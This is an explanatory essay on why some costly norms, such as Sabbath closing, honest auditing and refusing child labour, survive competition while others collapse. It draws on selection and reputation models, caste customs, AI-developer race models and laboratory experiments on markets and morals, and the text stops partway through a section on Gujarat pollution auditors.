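# Which costly norms have survived intense market competition, and why

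## What a costly norm is and why competition should remove it

A norm is a rule that members of a trade, a faith or an industry expect one another to follow, and they disapprove of those who do not. A costly norm lowers the profit or speed of a business that follows it when rivals do not. A bakery that closes on the Sabbath loses a day's sales to the bakery across the street. A shoe factory that employs no children has to pay adult wages, and an auditor who refuses to sign doubtful accounts may lose the client to one who will. Economists have argued since the 1950s that competitive markets should eliminate such norms, yet some have lasted for centuries. Why some costly norms survive and others do not is now a practical question for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because many safety measures people ask of them would slow a company down while its rivals carried on.

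Competitive pressure is how much business a firm loses, and how quickly, when a rival offers a lower price or releases a product sooner. It is high where buyers can switch easily, new firms can enter and margins are thin. A garment workshop bidding against fifty others faces far more of it than a village's only pharmacist.

Under competitive pressure, a costly norm can have one of three outcomes. It survives in practice if firms still behave differently because of it and still bear the cost. It survives only in name if they still profess it but it no longer changes what they do. It collapses if they no longer follow or profess it.

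Scholars of international relations disagree about when a norm counts as dead. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, examined four rules that others had pronounced dead or dying, among them the prohibition of torture and the duty to declare war. They concluded that states had modified or replaced these rules, or that the rules had become obsolete, and that a norm can withstand a great deal of non-compliance. Panke and Petersohn are more willing to say that norms die. They argue that when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders and the surroundings are changing, a precise norm dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings formally survives. Both positions may be right about norms as ideas. For markets, though, what matters is whether anyone still bears the cost of following the norm, and by that measure a vague rule that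 outlives every challenge may have survived only in name.

### The selection argument

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) gives the general form of the argument without assuming that business people are greedy or even competent. It treats the market as a process of natural selection in which firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be an hour later, although no traveller planned anything. Alchian added that firms cannot calculate the best course of action in an uncertain world, so they copy whatever the visibly successful firms have in common. A costly norm could therefore vanish without any manager deciding against it, because the firms that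 keep it fail and newcomers copy the survivors.

Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to discrimination in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). He measured the strength of a prejudice by the income its holder would give up to indulge it. *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999) summarises his argument that some employers have a "taste for discrimination" and give up profit to hire the kind of worker they prefer, but that competition in the product market drives out the practice over the long run. Kenneth Arrow stated the conclusion in 1973, writing, "Only the least discriminatory firms survive" (quoted in Pager, 2016, *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*).

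A costly norm can be odious or admirable. An employer who turns away good workers because of their race, when the neighbours expect it, is keeping a costly norm, just as a business that closes on the Sabbath or an honest auditor is. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, applied Becker's reasoning to child labour, bribery and the manipulation of company earnings. Shleifer also described a second way a norm can disappear. A firm that hires children can cut its price, and the lower price reduces the income of every other owner in the trade. Shleifer assumes that ethical conduct is like most goods, so owners choose less of it as they get poorer. A norm can therefore disappear from a market without any firm going bankrupt, because the existing firms change their behaviour.

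In a simple example, a product sells for 100 and costs 95 to make, and following a norm adds 3 to the cost. A firm that ignores the norm earns 5 a unit, and a firm that follows it earns 2. If both put all their profit back into production, and prices and costs stay the same, the first grows by about 5.3 per cent a year and the second by about 2 per cent. After twenty years, the first firm's output has multiplied by 2.8 and the second's by 1.5. Neither firm has failed, but the norm covers a smaller share of their combined output.

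The unbound firm now cuts its price to 97 and still earns 2 a unit. The firm that keeps the norm has costs of 98 a unit and must match the price or lose its customers, so it loses 1 on each unit it sells. It can close, drop the norm and earn 2 like its rival, or find somebody to cover the loss.

People who use this argument often forget that, in Alchian's account, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one, and has to beat only its actual competitors. In the example, the scrupulous firm stays in business at any price above 98, though it is smaller than it might have been. If every rival also bears the extra cost of 3, that cost need not put any of them at a disadvantage.

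Pager tested how strong selection is in practice among employers in New York City. In 2004, matched teams of Black, white and Latino men with equivalent invented CVs applied in person for jobs at 170 businesses. Pager later traced 139 of these businesses in a commercial database, and 33 of the 139 had shown evidence of discriminating against the Black applicant. By 2010, after the financial crisis, 36 per cent of the discriminating employers had gone out of business, against 17 per cent of the others. Differences in size, sales and industry did not explain the gap. Pager was cautious about blaming discrimination for the closures, since an employer who hires by gut feeling may also invest by gut feeling. Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, found a similar pattern in the employment of women. Firms that started out with very few women for their industry closed about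 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share, and those that survived hired more women over time. This increase in hiring looks like the change of conduct that Shleifer described, happening alongside the closures.

These results fit the prediction that competition works against discrimination, but they give less support to the claim that its effect is strong. Nearly two thirds of the discriminating employers in Pager's study survived a severe recession. Pager also describes a 2002 study of manufacturing plants by Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, which found that plants employing more women were more profitable but found no matching pattern in growth or changes of ownership over five years. The argument requires less profitable firms to grow more slowly, though five years may have been too short to see this. Becker conceded in an encyclopedia article, *Discrimination, Economic*, that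 discrimination exists and at times flourishes in competitive economies.

### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four assumptions about the market. Buyers care only about price and quality, not about how firms behave. Entry is free, so a firm that ignores the norm can always come in and undercut those that keep it. Nothing stops rivals from ignoring the norm or punishes them for doing so. Owners seek only profit, or at least cannot pay for anything else for long. The argument also rests on a more basic assumption, that the norm costs more than it brings in.

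Each of these can fail. In the Open University's teaching material on Becker's model, new firms push the price down until the higher-cost discriminating firms have to leave, but competition does not erode discrimination where newcomers face substantial barriers. Rivals do not always stay free to ignore the norm either. Becker observed that people in several countries had successfully asked their governments for protection from the "unfair" competition of minorities, which can help a costly prejudice survive.

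*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of buyers: those who want better conduct from the seller, those who do not care, and those who buy more when the seller behaves worse. The last group includes officials who expect bribes and patients who want more opioids than a careful doctor would prescribe. A scrupulous firm facing such buyers loses sales even if it charges the same price as its rivals.

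Seven mechanisms can keep a costly norm alive, and each works by breaking one of the five assumptions:

- Buyer premium: buyers pay more for conduct they can verify, enough in the example to cover the extra 3.
- Expulsion: a group shuts rule-breakers out of something they need, such as credit or membership, and the loss outweighs the 3 they saved.
- Gatekeeper: a party that every firm must deal with, for instance an insurer or a stock exchange, refuses rule-breakers.
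- Uniform legal duty: the law puts the same cost on every rival, so that nobody can sell at 97 without losing money.
- Sheltered profits: limited competition holds the price near 100 and leaves the firm enough profit to pay for the norm.
- Self-paying norm: keeping the norm saves or earns more than it costs, perhaps through fewer accidents.
- Accepted loss: owners, workers or believers knowingly take a lower return.

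These ways of covering a norm's cost probably differ a good deal in how long they can last. Workers who accept 3 less in wages because they respect the firm bring its cost back down to 95, and this can continue as long as the firm can find such workers. An owner can cover a loss of 1 on every unit only until the money runs out. Sheltered profits last until a competitor finds a way into the market. Shleifer thought that protests could persuade Nike, which earns extra profit from its name, to keep children out of its factories, but that persuasion rarely works on competitors with no profit to spare.

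Two objections go beyond these exceptions. Dewatripont and Tirole deny that fiercer competition generally worsens conduct. They argue that when competition is fiercer, a firm with scruples loses more customers, but each lost customer was worth less, and under certain formal conditions the two effects cancel. They make an exception for firms whose standards are so high that competition pushes them into loss, such as the firm facing a price of 97. Shleifer himself objects that, in the very long run, competition makes societies richer, and richer societies spend more on ethical conduct, both as buyers and through government enforcement. That may well be true of child labour over a century, but it does little to help a subcontractor who refuses to hire children this year, and Shleifer did not expect such a firm to survive.

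### Why surviving norms mislead

Looking for what surviving norms share is an unreliable way to find out what protects a costly norm, because surviving norms leave far more records than abandoned ones. For example, a hallmark still used on silver has an office, an archive and a historian, while a rule that a few workshops dropped after ten years may have left only one complaint in a trade paper.

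Management researchers have the same problem when they study companies. Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that the organisations we can observe are survivors of a process that removed a large part of the original population, so practices with no effect on performance can look like causes of success. Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell gives students the example that all successful executives brush their teeth. Similarly, if every surviving norm had a written code and an annual meeting, we could not conclude that these helped it survive without checking whether the failed norms had them too.

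Businesses can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the two players are level again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if their heirs continued the game, a dozen or so would still be going after a thousand years. A business that has lasted a century may therefore owe nothing to its methods. To judge whether luck explains its survival, one would first need to know how many businesses started.

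A norm may also have lasted because it never required much. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, responding to scholars who had seen that states mostly obey their treaties with little enforcement and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 per cent has hurt the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds few in either place. But an orchestra short of rehearsal can play easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments similarly avoid signing treaties they expect to break.

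Downs and his co-authors therefore ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their model of two countries that each start with a 100 per cent tariff, the threat of two periods of retaliation can protect a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

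The same caution applies to Becker's discriminating employers. Where a union or an equal-pay law sets the same wage for everyone, an employer who refuses to hire minority workers loses no money by it, because they are no cheaper than anyone else. If discrimination persists under such a rule, that is not evidence that costly norms survive competition.

How much a case can prove depends on three checks. The first is what the norm cost, ideally as a share of the profit margin. A cost of 3 against a margin of 5 is a severe test, while the same cost against a margin of 50 is a mild one. The second is how hard rivals pressed, which depends on whether there were competitors who ignored the norm, could reach the same buyers and did cut their prices. The third is whether the conduct lasted or only the wording. The useful evidence for this is records of wages, inspections, closing days and expulsions,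 rather than mission statements, which show what a firm professes. A norm that passes all three checks is worth explaining, and more so if a similar norm collapsed nearby.

### Costly safety norms in AI

A safety norm is costly for a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, if keeping it means releasing later, spending more or offering less than a rival that ignores it. Being late can hurt as much as being expensive, since a developer that holds back a finished model until its tests are complete may give a competitor several weeks with the best product on the market. Outside testing takes staff time, can postpone a release and may turn up unwelcome results. Monitoring a model while it works uses computing power that could have served paying customers or trained the next model. Much safety work is not costly in this sense. Customers do not want a model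 that deletes their files, for example, so developers have reason to fix that fault without a norm. Costly norms mostly protect people who are not customers. Developers set out some of them in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities in a model to the safeguards it then requires. Potentially the most costly rule in such a policy is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if those safeguards are not ready.

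## What economic models predict

A firm that secretly cuts corners saves money only until its customers find out. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the prospect of losing future sales is enough by itself to keep a firm honest. In their model, no court enforces contracts, and managers "place no value on honesty per se".

### The price of honesty

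The threat of losing its reputation deters a firm from cheating only if that reputation earns it a profit. Suppose honest work costs 10 a unit and shoddy work costs 8. Customers cannot tell the difference when they buy, but they discover it after a year and never come back. If competition has pushed the price down to 10, an honest firm makes no profit, so it loses nothing if it cheats, makes 2 a unit for a year and then closes. Klein and Leffler stress that this happens even if every cheated customer warns every other customer.

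The price therefore has to stay above the cost of honest work. The size of the gap is easiest to work out in the version by Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, where each firm sells one unit per period. Call the price p, the cost of honest work cH, the cost of shoddy work cL and the yearly interest rate r. A firm that stays honest forever earns p − cH every year, starting now, which is worth (p − cH)(1 + r)/r today. A cheat earns more each year, p − cL, but only for the T years before customers notice. That is worth (p − cL)(1 + r)/r multiplied by 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T. Honesty pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

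p ≥ cH + (cH − cL)((1 + r)^T − 1)

At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the price in the example must be at least 10.20 if customers take one year to notice cheating, 11.22 if they take five, and 13.19, almost a third above cost, if they take ten. At 10.20, a cheat makes 2.20 once, while an honest firm makes 0.20 now and in every later year, which is also worth 2.20 today.

Customers may never discover some faults. Shapiro gives the example of safety features, which customers find hard to judge even after buying them. If customers have a one-in-ten chance each year of catching a cheat, the necessary price is 12 under his formula.

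Klein and Leffler argue that a new firm can't undercut this arrangement by charging 10.05, because customers who know what honest work costs will take so low a price as a sign of shoddy goods. New firms instead compete by spending on things that lose their value if the firm loses its good name, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. In Shapiro's model, newcomers have to sell honest goods at the price of shoddy ones until they have proved themselves. In the example with one-year detection, a newcomer loses 2 in its first year and then earns 0.20 a year, an ordinary 10 per cent return on the 2 it gave up. The honest firm charges more than its costs but is no more profitable than any other investment, so new firms stop entering. The buyer premium is most durable in this form because it survives free entry and doesn't depend on a generous owner.

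A price premium can keep a firm honest only if the firm might lose later sales by cheating. If everyone knows the date on which a firm will stop trading, it has no later sales to lose in its last year, so no premium can keep it honest then. Customers will therefore pay only the price of shoddy goods that year, which removes the firm's reason to be honest the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the premium fails from the start. Klein and Leffler add that a premium can still work if customers know the firm will close one day but not when.

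The premium also protects only what customers care about. A shirt sewn by a child looks and wears like any other, and a buyer who doesn't care who sewed it will not pay 10.20 for one made by an adult. Likewise, a customer who doesn't care about strangers' safety will not pay extra for a safeguard that protects only strangers from an AI system. Where customers do care, a legal minimum standard lowers the premium needed to keep sellers honest, because it limits how much they can save by cheating. If the law raises the cost of the worst permitted work from 8 to 9, the price needed when cheating takes five years to detect falls from 11.22 to 10.61.

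### Customs that punish anyone who deals with a rule-breaker

A norm can also survive competition when customers gain nothing from it, and even when it harms most of the people who keep it. *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof 1976) shows how this can happen in a model of a caste code that reserves certain jobs for certain castes. An employer who ignored the code could hire able workers cheaply and undercut everyone else, which is how Becker expected competition to wear down discrimination. But in Akerlof's model, anyone who breaks the code becomes an outcaste, and so does anyone who deals with an outcaste. Customers therefore avoid the employer's cheaper goods, because if they bought them they would lose the chance to trade with the rest of the community.

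In this model, people obey caste rules because they expect others to shun them if they don't, even if nobody approves of caste. Because they obey, the community hardly ever has to carry out the threat. A single employer cannot break the custom, but a group large enough to live by trading among its own members can, and so can outside customers who do not care about the code. This is the strongest form of expulsion, and its strength depends on how much of a firm's business passes through the community that enforces it.

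Akerlof returned to the subject in a 1980 paper on social custom. In his model, breaking a custom damages a person's reputation, and the damage is greater when more of the neighbours believe in the custom. Belief fades if people see the custom widely ignored. The same custom can therefore be universal in one town and extinct in the next, with both situations stable. Jindani and Young (2023), in *The dynamics of costly social norms*, describe Akerlof's outcomes as "inefficient equilibrium traps".

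In Jindani and Young's model, unlike Akerlof's, people can keep part of a norm. Each person chooses among several versions of a practice, from costless to very costly, and bears the cost of that version plus the disapproval of everyone who chose a different one. Disapproval never shrinks as the gap between two versions widens, but it can grow in different ways, which affects how a norm ends.

Suppose a practice costs 6, a half-hearted version costs 3, and everyone currently keeps the full version. If neighbours impose a penalty of 5 for any departure, the half-hearted version saves less than the penalty, but dropping the practice saves more, so people go straight from full observance to none. If neighbours instead impose a penalty of 2 for going halfway and 8 for giving up, people go halfway. Once the half-hearted version is the norm, dropping it again saves 3 and brings a penalty of 2, so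 the practice can disappear without anyone abandoning it all at once.

Duelling ended suddenly in the United Kingdom in the mid-nineteenth century. In France it continued, but duellists went back to swords and agreed in advance to stop at first blood. The share of French duels that killed somebody fell from more than a third early in the century to about 2 per cent in its second half. The French still professed the norm but had removed most of its cost. A safety norm could weaken in the same way if a company that once tested each product for twelve weeks cut testing to eight weeks and then to three, with no single cut large enough to cause a scandal.

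The people in Jindani and Young's model suffer for their norms but never go out of business, so the model is of limited use for understanding markets. A firm whose owner fears the neighbours' disapproval still loses money if a rival in another town sells below the firm's costs. Social pressure protects a costly norm in a competitive market only if it also reaches the rival or the rival's customers, as it does in the caste model.

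### Does fiercer competition make conduct worse?

Shleifer thinks competition generally erodes costly norms, at least in the short run, while Dewatripont and Tirole think it has no effect on them in many markets. They disagree less than they appear to, and a little arithmetic shows where they differ.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers, makes a profit of 10 on each, and has already set its most profitable price. Charging 1 more would gain it nothing, because it would collect roughly another 1,000 from its customers but lose about 100 of them, who were worth 10 each. If competition becomes fiercer, so that the same price rise would drive away 200 customers, the firm's best price leaves it a profit of only 5 per customer, and the 200 it would lose are again worth 1,000 in total. A norm that adds 1 to the cost of each unit therefore costs the firm about 1,000 in either market, whether it raises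 its price or absorbs the expense. In both markets, an owner will pay for good conduct if they think it is worth 1,500, but not if they think it is worth 500.

By that argument, the intensity of competition does not matter. But 1,000 is a tenth of the firm's profit in the first market and a fifth in the second. Owners who buy less good conduct as they get poorer, as Shleifer describes, may well drop the norm in the second market. The two sides therefore disagree about whether owners become less willing to pay for a norm as their profits fall.

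Shleifer's hope that growing wealth will restore good conduct in the long run rests on the same assumption. To save a particular norm, incomes would have to rise quickly enough to change how buyers and governments behave before scrupulous firms became too small to matter. Experimenters have since directly measured how markets affect moral choices, although over minutes rather than decades.

### Races to be first

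Incomes grow too slowly to help a norm survive a contest that ends within a few years. Reputation may not help much either, because a firm that expects to win or lose its market for good has few later sales to protect. Its situation is close to that of a firm that knows which year will be its last, and Klein and Leffler's price premium fails in that case. Most formal models of AI development describe contests of this kind.

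*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level, so a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause one. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing.

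A team that trims its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With many rivals those cases are rare, so the added risk matters little to the team. When nobody knows how capable any team is, the n teams all settle on a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. If μ and e both equal 1, a race between two teams ends in disaster half the time and a race between five ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. Halving e, the enmity between teams, removes the risk with two teams and cuts it to 60 per cent with five.

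In the two-team race, more information increases the risk. It rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67 per cent if both teams know everything. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but Armstrong and his co-authors found one exception. Extra teams make it safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. All these results depend on the assumption that any added safety directly reduces a team's chance of winning. The teams also choose only once, so none can reward a rival for being careful.

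*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they would lose, on average, from reaching AGI. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. This assumes that no firm can escape the disaster by staying out. The paper also finds that when there are few firms, giving them more resources can reduce the danger, because each can then put more into safety as well as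 speed.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate how much of AI companies' haste comes from the wish to win and how much from indifference to risks that fall on others. In the model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human experts in every field. When they race, they cross this period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 per cent of the gap if it is removed before the indifference to others' risks, and 65 per cent on average across both orders of removal.

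These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies in the model raced at the assumed speed. The calculation shows only how strong the desire to win would have to be to explain such a race.

A developer can also cut corners by releasing a finished product too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with an AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now and learn from the market whether it is safe, or spend the first period running imperfect tests. The first to release gets a larger share of customers, and a firm whose product causes harm pays for only part of that harm. If the advantage of being first is large, both may release too soon. Sometimes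 each does so only because it expects the other to, which Choi and his colleagues attribute to a fear of missing out.

They also found that firms can release too little. If the two systems are so similar that one firm's experience reveals whether the other's is safe, and testing is not very informative, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little, and finally to a point where neither would release even if they were cooperating. These results depend heavily on the assumption that a firm can withdraw a faulty system with no further harm. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad advice better than a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already on thousands of other people's computers.

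### When rivals can respond to restraint

The companies in these races mostly cannot respond to a rival's caution by being cautious themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), however, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of that research. Suppose the profits of two equal firms grow by 6 per cent a year if both race and by 3 per cent if both keep pace with safety research. Together the firms then do better by keeping pace with the research if racing carries a steady disaster risk of at least 3 per cent a year.

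That does not guarantee that they will pace, because each is still tempted to get ahead. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At high risk, only pacing is stable. The range of risk levels at which pacing is stable grows if safety research moves faster or if the firms care more about later profits. It shrinks if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival reacts.

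An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue forever, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if each firm has too little trust that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. Better monitoring can do some harm at first, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

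*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a competitor faces the same expected loss from a shared disaster whether it moves first or waits, so making the disaster worse does not slow the race. That reasoning is sound if the rival will carry on regardless and take the same risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, a firm that holds back can change what its rival does and so change the chance of disaster.

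Promises with penalties are another way to make restraint mutual. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, simulated 100 developers who meet in pairs, race for a large prize and tend to copy whoever is doing well, much as Alchian's firms do. Developers can pay for safety precautions or skip them, in which case they move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, developers adopt safe work without outside pressure when the risk of disaster exceeds about 78 per cent. Below about 33 per cent, the group is better off taking the risk. Between those levels, safety would be better for the group, but imitation leads most developers to abandon it.

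Han and his colleagues then let each pair promise in advance to work safely. The promise binds only if both make it, and either the partner or an outside institution punishes a developer who breaks it by slowing that developer down. Developers who refuse to promise aren't punished, but they are at a disadvantage because those willing to promise will race against them. This made the middle range safer than punishment alone did, and it left developers free to go fast where the risk was low, whereas a general penalty on unsafe work would have slowed them there too.

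The hopeful result depends partly on who suffers from a disaster. In the basic version of this model, set out in *To regulate or not* (2019), a disaster harms only the unsafe developer, so a careful developer keeps its winnings when a reckless one fails. If the disaster ruined both, careful developers would earn less, and a promise would need heavier penalties or more reliable detection to survive.

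### The quantities that would settle the disagreements

Findings about openness conflict. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hiding them makes restraint harder. Gan finds that companies would slow to the cooperative pace if all of them published their discoveries at once, since nobody could then get ahead. The findings are compatible if the effect of openness depends on whether firms can act on what they learn. In Armstrong's model, teams see how close the race is but can choose only once, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can respond to a breach. It would therefore help to measure separately how long rivals take to learn who is ahead and how long they take to learn that somebody has broken a rule. The second delay is the T in the reputation formula, where increasing T from one year to five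 multiplies the necessary premium by six.

A developer considering a pause on its own needs to know how its rivals would respond. According to Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, competitors should slow down if one firm credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, companies slow down only partially, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule would. In a different kind of contest, they might not slow down at all. The dates when rivals release models after one developer announces a delay would be direct evidence, and there have been a few such cases among AI developers since 2023.

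Hardly anyone has measured how much a developer loses from a month's delay, although the race models depend on it. The useful figures are the share of customers a late developer loses and how many of them later return. If most return, the rush to release that Choi and his colleagues describe should weaken, and a costly test is mainly an expense. If most never return, even a developer with large profits may not be able to afford the norm.

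The models also disagree about whether greater danger makes developers more careful. It does in Fudenberg and Koh's work and in Han's, but not in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The difference depends largely on what share of the harm from an accident would fall on the developer who caused it, through liability, lost customers or withdrawn insurance, and how much of the rest would fall on competitors who had kept the rules.

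## Experiments on markets, inspectors and moral choices

Experimenters can measure how much money people will give up to avoid harming someone else, which economists have to assume in their models. Experimenters can also change one condition for a randomly chosen half of the participants and see whether that half behaves differently.

### A mouse or ten euros

In May 2012, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research and would have died anyway, but the experimenters bought and looked after every mouse participants saved. Some of the 787 participants chose alone between 10 euros and a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to divide 20 euros. If they agreed on a split, they took the money and the mouse died. They played ten rounds, but only one, drawn at random,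 counted.

Of those who chose alone, 45.9 per cent took the money, while 72.2 per cent of the sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less. When the goods had no moral significance, people behaved much the same alone and in the market. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, Falk explains that traders in a large market can excuse themselves by thinking, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." The firms in Bueno de Mesquita's model of an AI race reason similarly about a disaster they could not escape by staying out.

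Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, objected that the two groups had faced different kinds of choice. Shoppers rarely haggle. They take or leave the price, as when they decide whether to pay extra for fair-trade chocolate. By that standard, the people who chose alone were the ones in a market, and the experiment suggests that markets protect morals. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a market, since many firms do haggle with their suppliers.

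Their other objection is stronger. Almost the same share of mice died in both groups, 45.9 per cent when people chose alone and 47.7 per cent when they bargained in pairs. Falk and Szech had argued that because a deal takes two willing people, only about 21 per cent of pairs (0.459 × 0.459) would have made one if traders had kept the scruples of those who chose alone. Breyer and Weimann replied that this calculation is wrong, because a seller content with 4 euros can trade with a buyer who insists on 15. The correct figure is therefore above 21 per cent, and how far above depends on how many people would have let the mouse die for much less than 10 euros.

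The traders also had ten chances to give in, while the people who chose alone had one. Falk and Szech used the lowest price each seller would accept in any round. Somebody who refuses 10 euros nineteen times out of twenty has a 5 per cent chance of giving in if asked once, but a 40 per cent chance of giving in at least once if asked ten times.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. In the market version, pairs of students in Zurich had three minutes to agree on how to split 20 Swiss francs, and any agreement cancelled a 60-franc donation towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. In the version without a market, one student decided which splits to accept and the other had no say. Some students played their version once and others played it ten times. The researchers found the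 same kind of gap as Falk and Szech when they compared a single choice made alone with ten rounds of trading. The other comparisons showed that repetition, not trading, had caused the gap.

That result refutes the original charge against markets. But if repeated temptation wears down people's scruples, businesses are exposed to it whether or not they haggle, because a factory owner can save money by cutting corners every month.

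### Buyers who pay to spare a stranger

Real buyers can sometimes choose a less harmful product, an option Falk and Szech's traders did not have, and the buyer premium depends on their willingness to pay for it. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market in which sellers could offer a cheap product that cost a third person money or a more expensive one that reduced the harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers kept choosing the less harmful product, and it sold at a higher price.

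*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, reports that this behaviour generally held up when more sellers competed and when buyers had less information. People were slightly less fair in the market than when they made comparable choices individually. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists one replication, from 2019, which succeeded. The replication also found that people were only slightly affected by whether the harm was concentrated or spread out.

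Shleifer assumed that people buy more ethical conduct as they get richer. Bartling, Valero and Weber tested this by raising buyers' incomes in a laboratory market, and the share of responsible purchases rose. Because they varied the incomes of buyers, the experiment does not settle whether owners drop a norm when their profits shrink.

### One question, 45 experiments

Small details of an experiment, such as the number of rounds, can evidently change its result. To measure how much they matter, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked independent research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and 95 teams submitted one. The organisers then ran 45 of the designs, picked at random, on 18,123 people, with about 400 in each.

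In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each answer they said was correct. In the competitive version, they earned another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a rival. In a second design, participants did a tedious task, with or without a £10 prize for the best of 25 people, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

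On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the typical person in a competitive group behaved like someone at about the 47th percentile of the group without competition.

Results differed across the designs far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. By their strict standard, four designs gave clear evidence that competition made behaviour worse and one gave clear evidence that it made behaviour better. Two teams that had each run only one of these experiments could easily have published opposite conclusions.

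The designs most relevant to costly norms are the 26, out of 45, in which bad behaviour helps a person win, as in the puzzle contest. The researchers found no reliable sign that this feature changed the effect, but they had too few designs to detect a modest difference. They also found no clear evidence of harm in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

The participants were all competing online against strangers for small sums, so the average effect is weak evidence about a company that could lose its largest customer. Selection in markets could also be strong even if the average effect is small, because selection does not require anybody's values to change.

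### Who pays the inspector

Honest inspection can be a costly norm. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Many of these plants choose and pay their own private auditor. An audit with all the required measurements cost about 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. An auditor who took all the measurements at that price would have lost about 16,000 rupees, and reporting the results might then have driven the client away.

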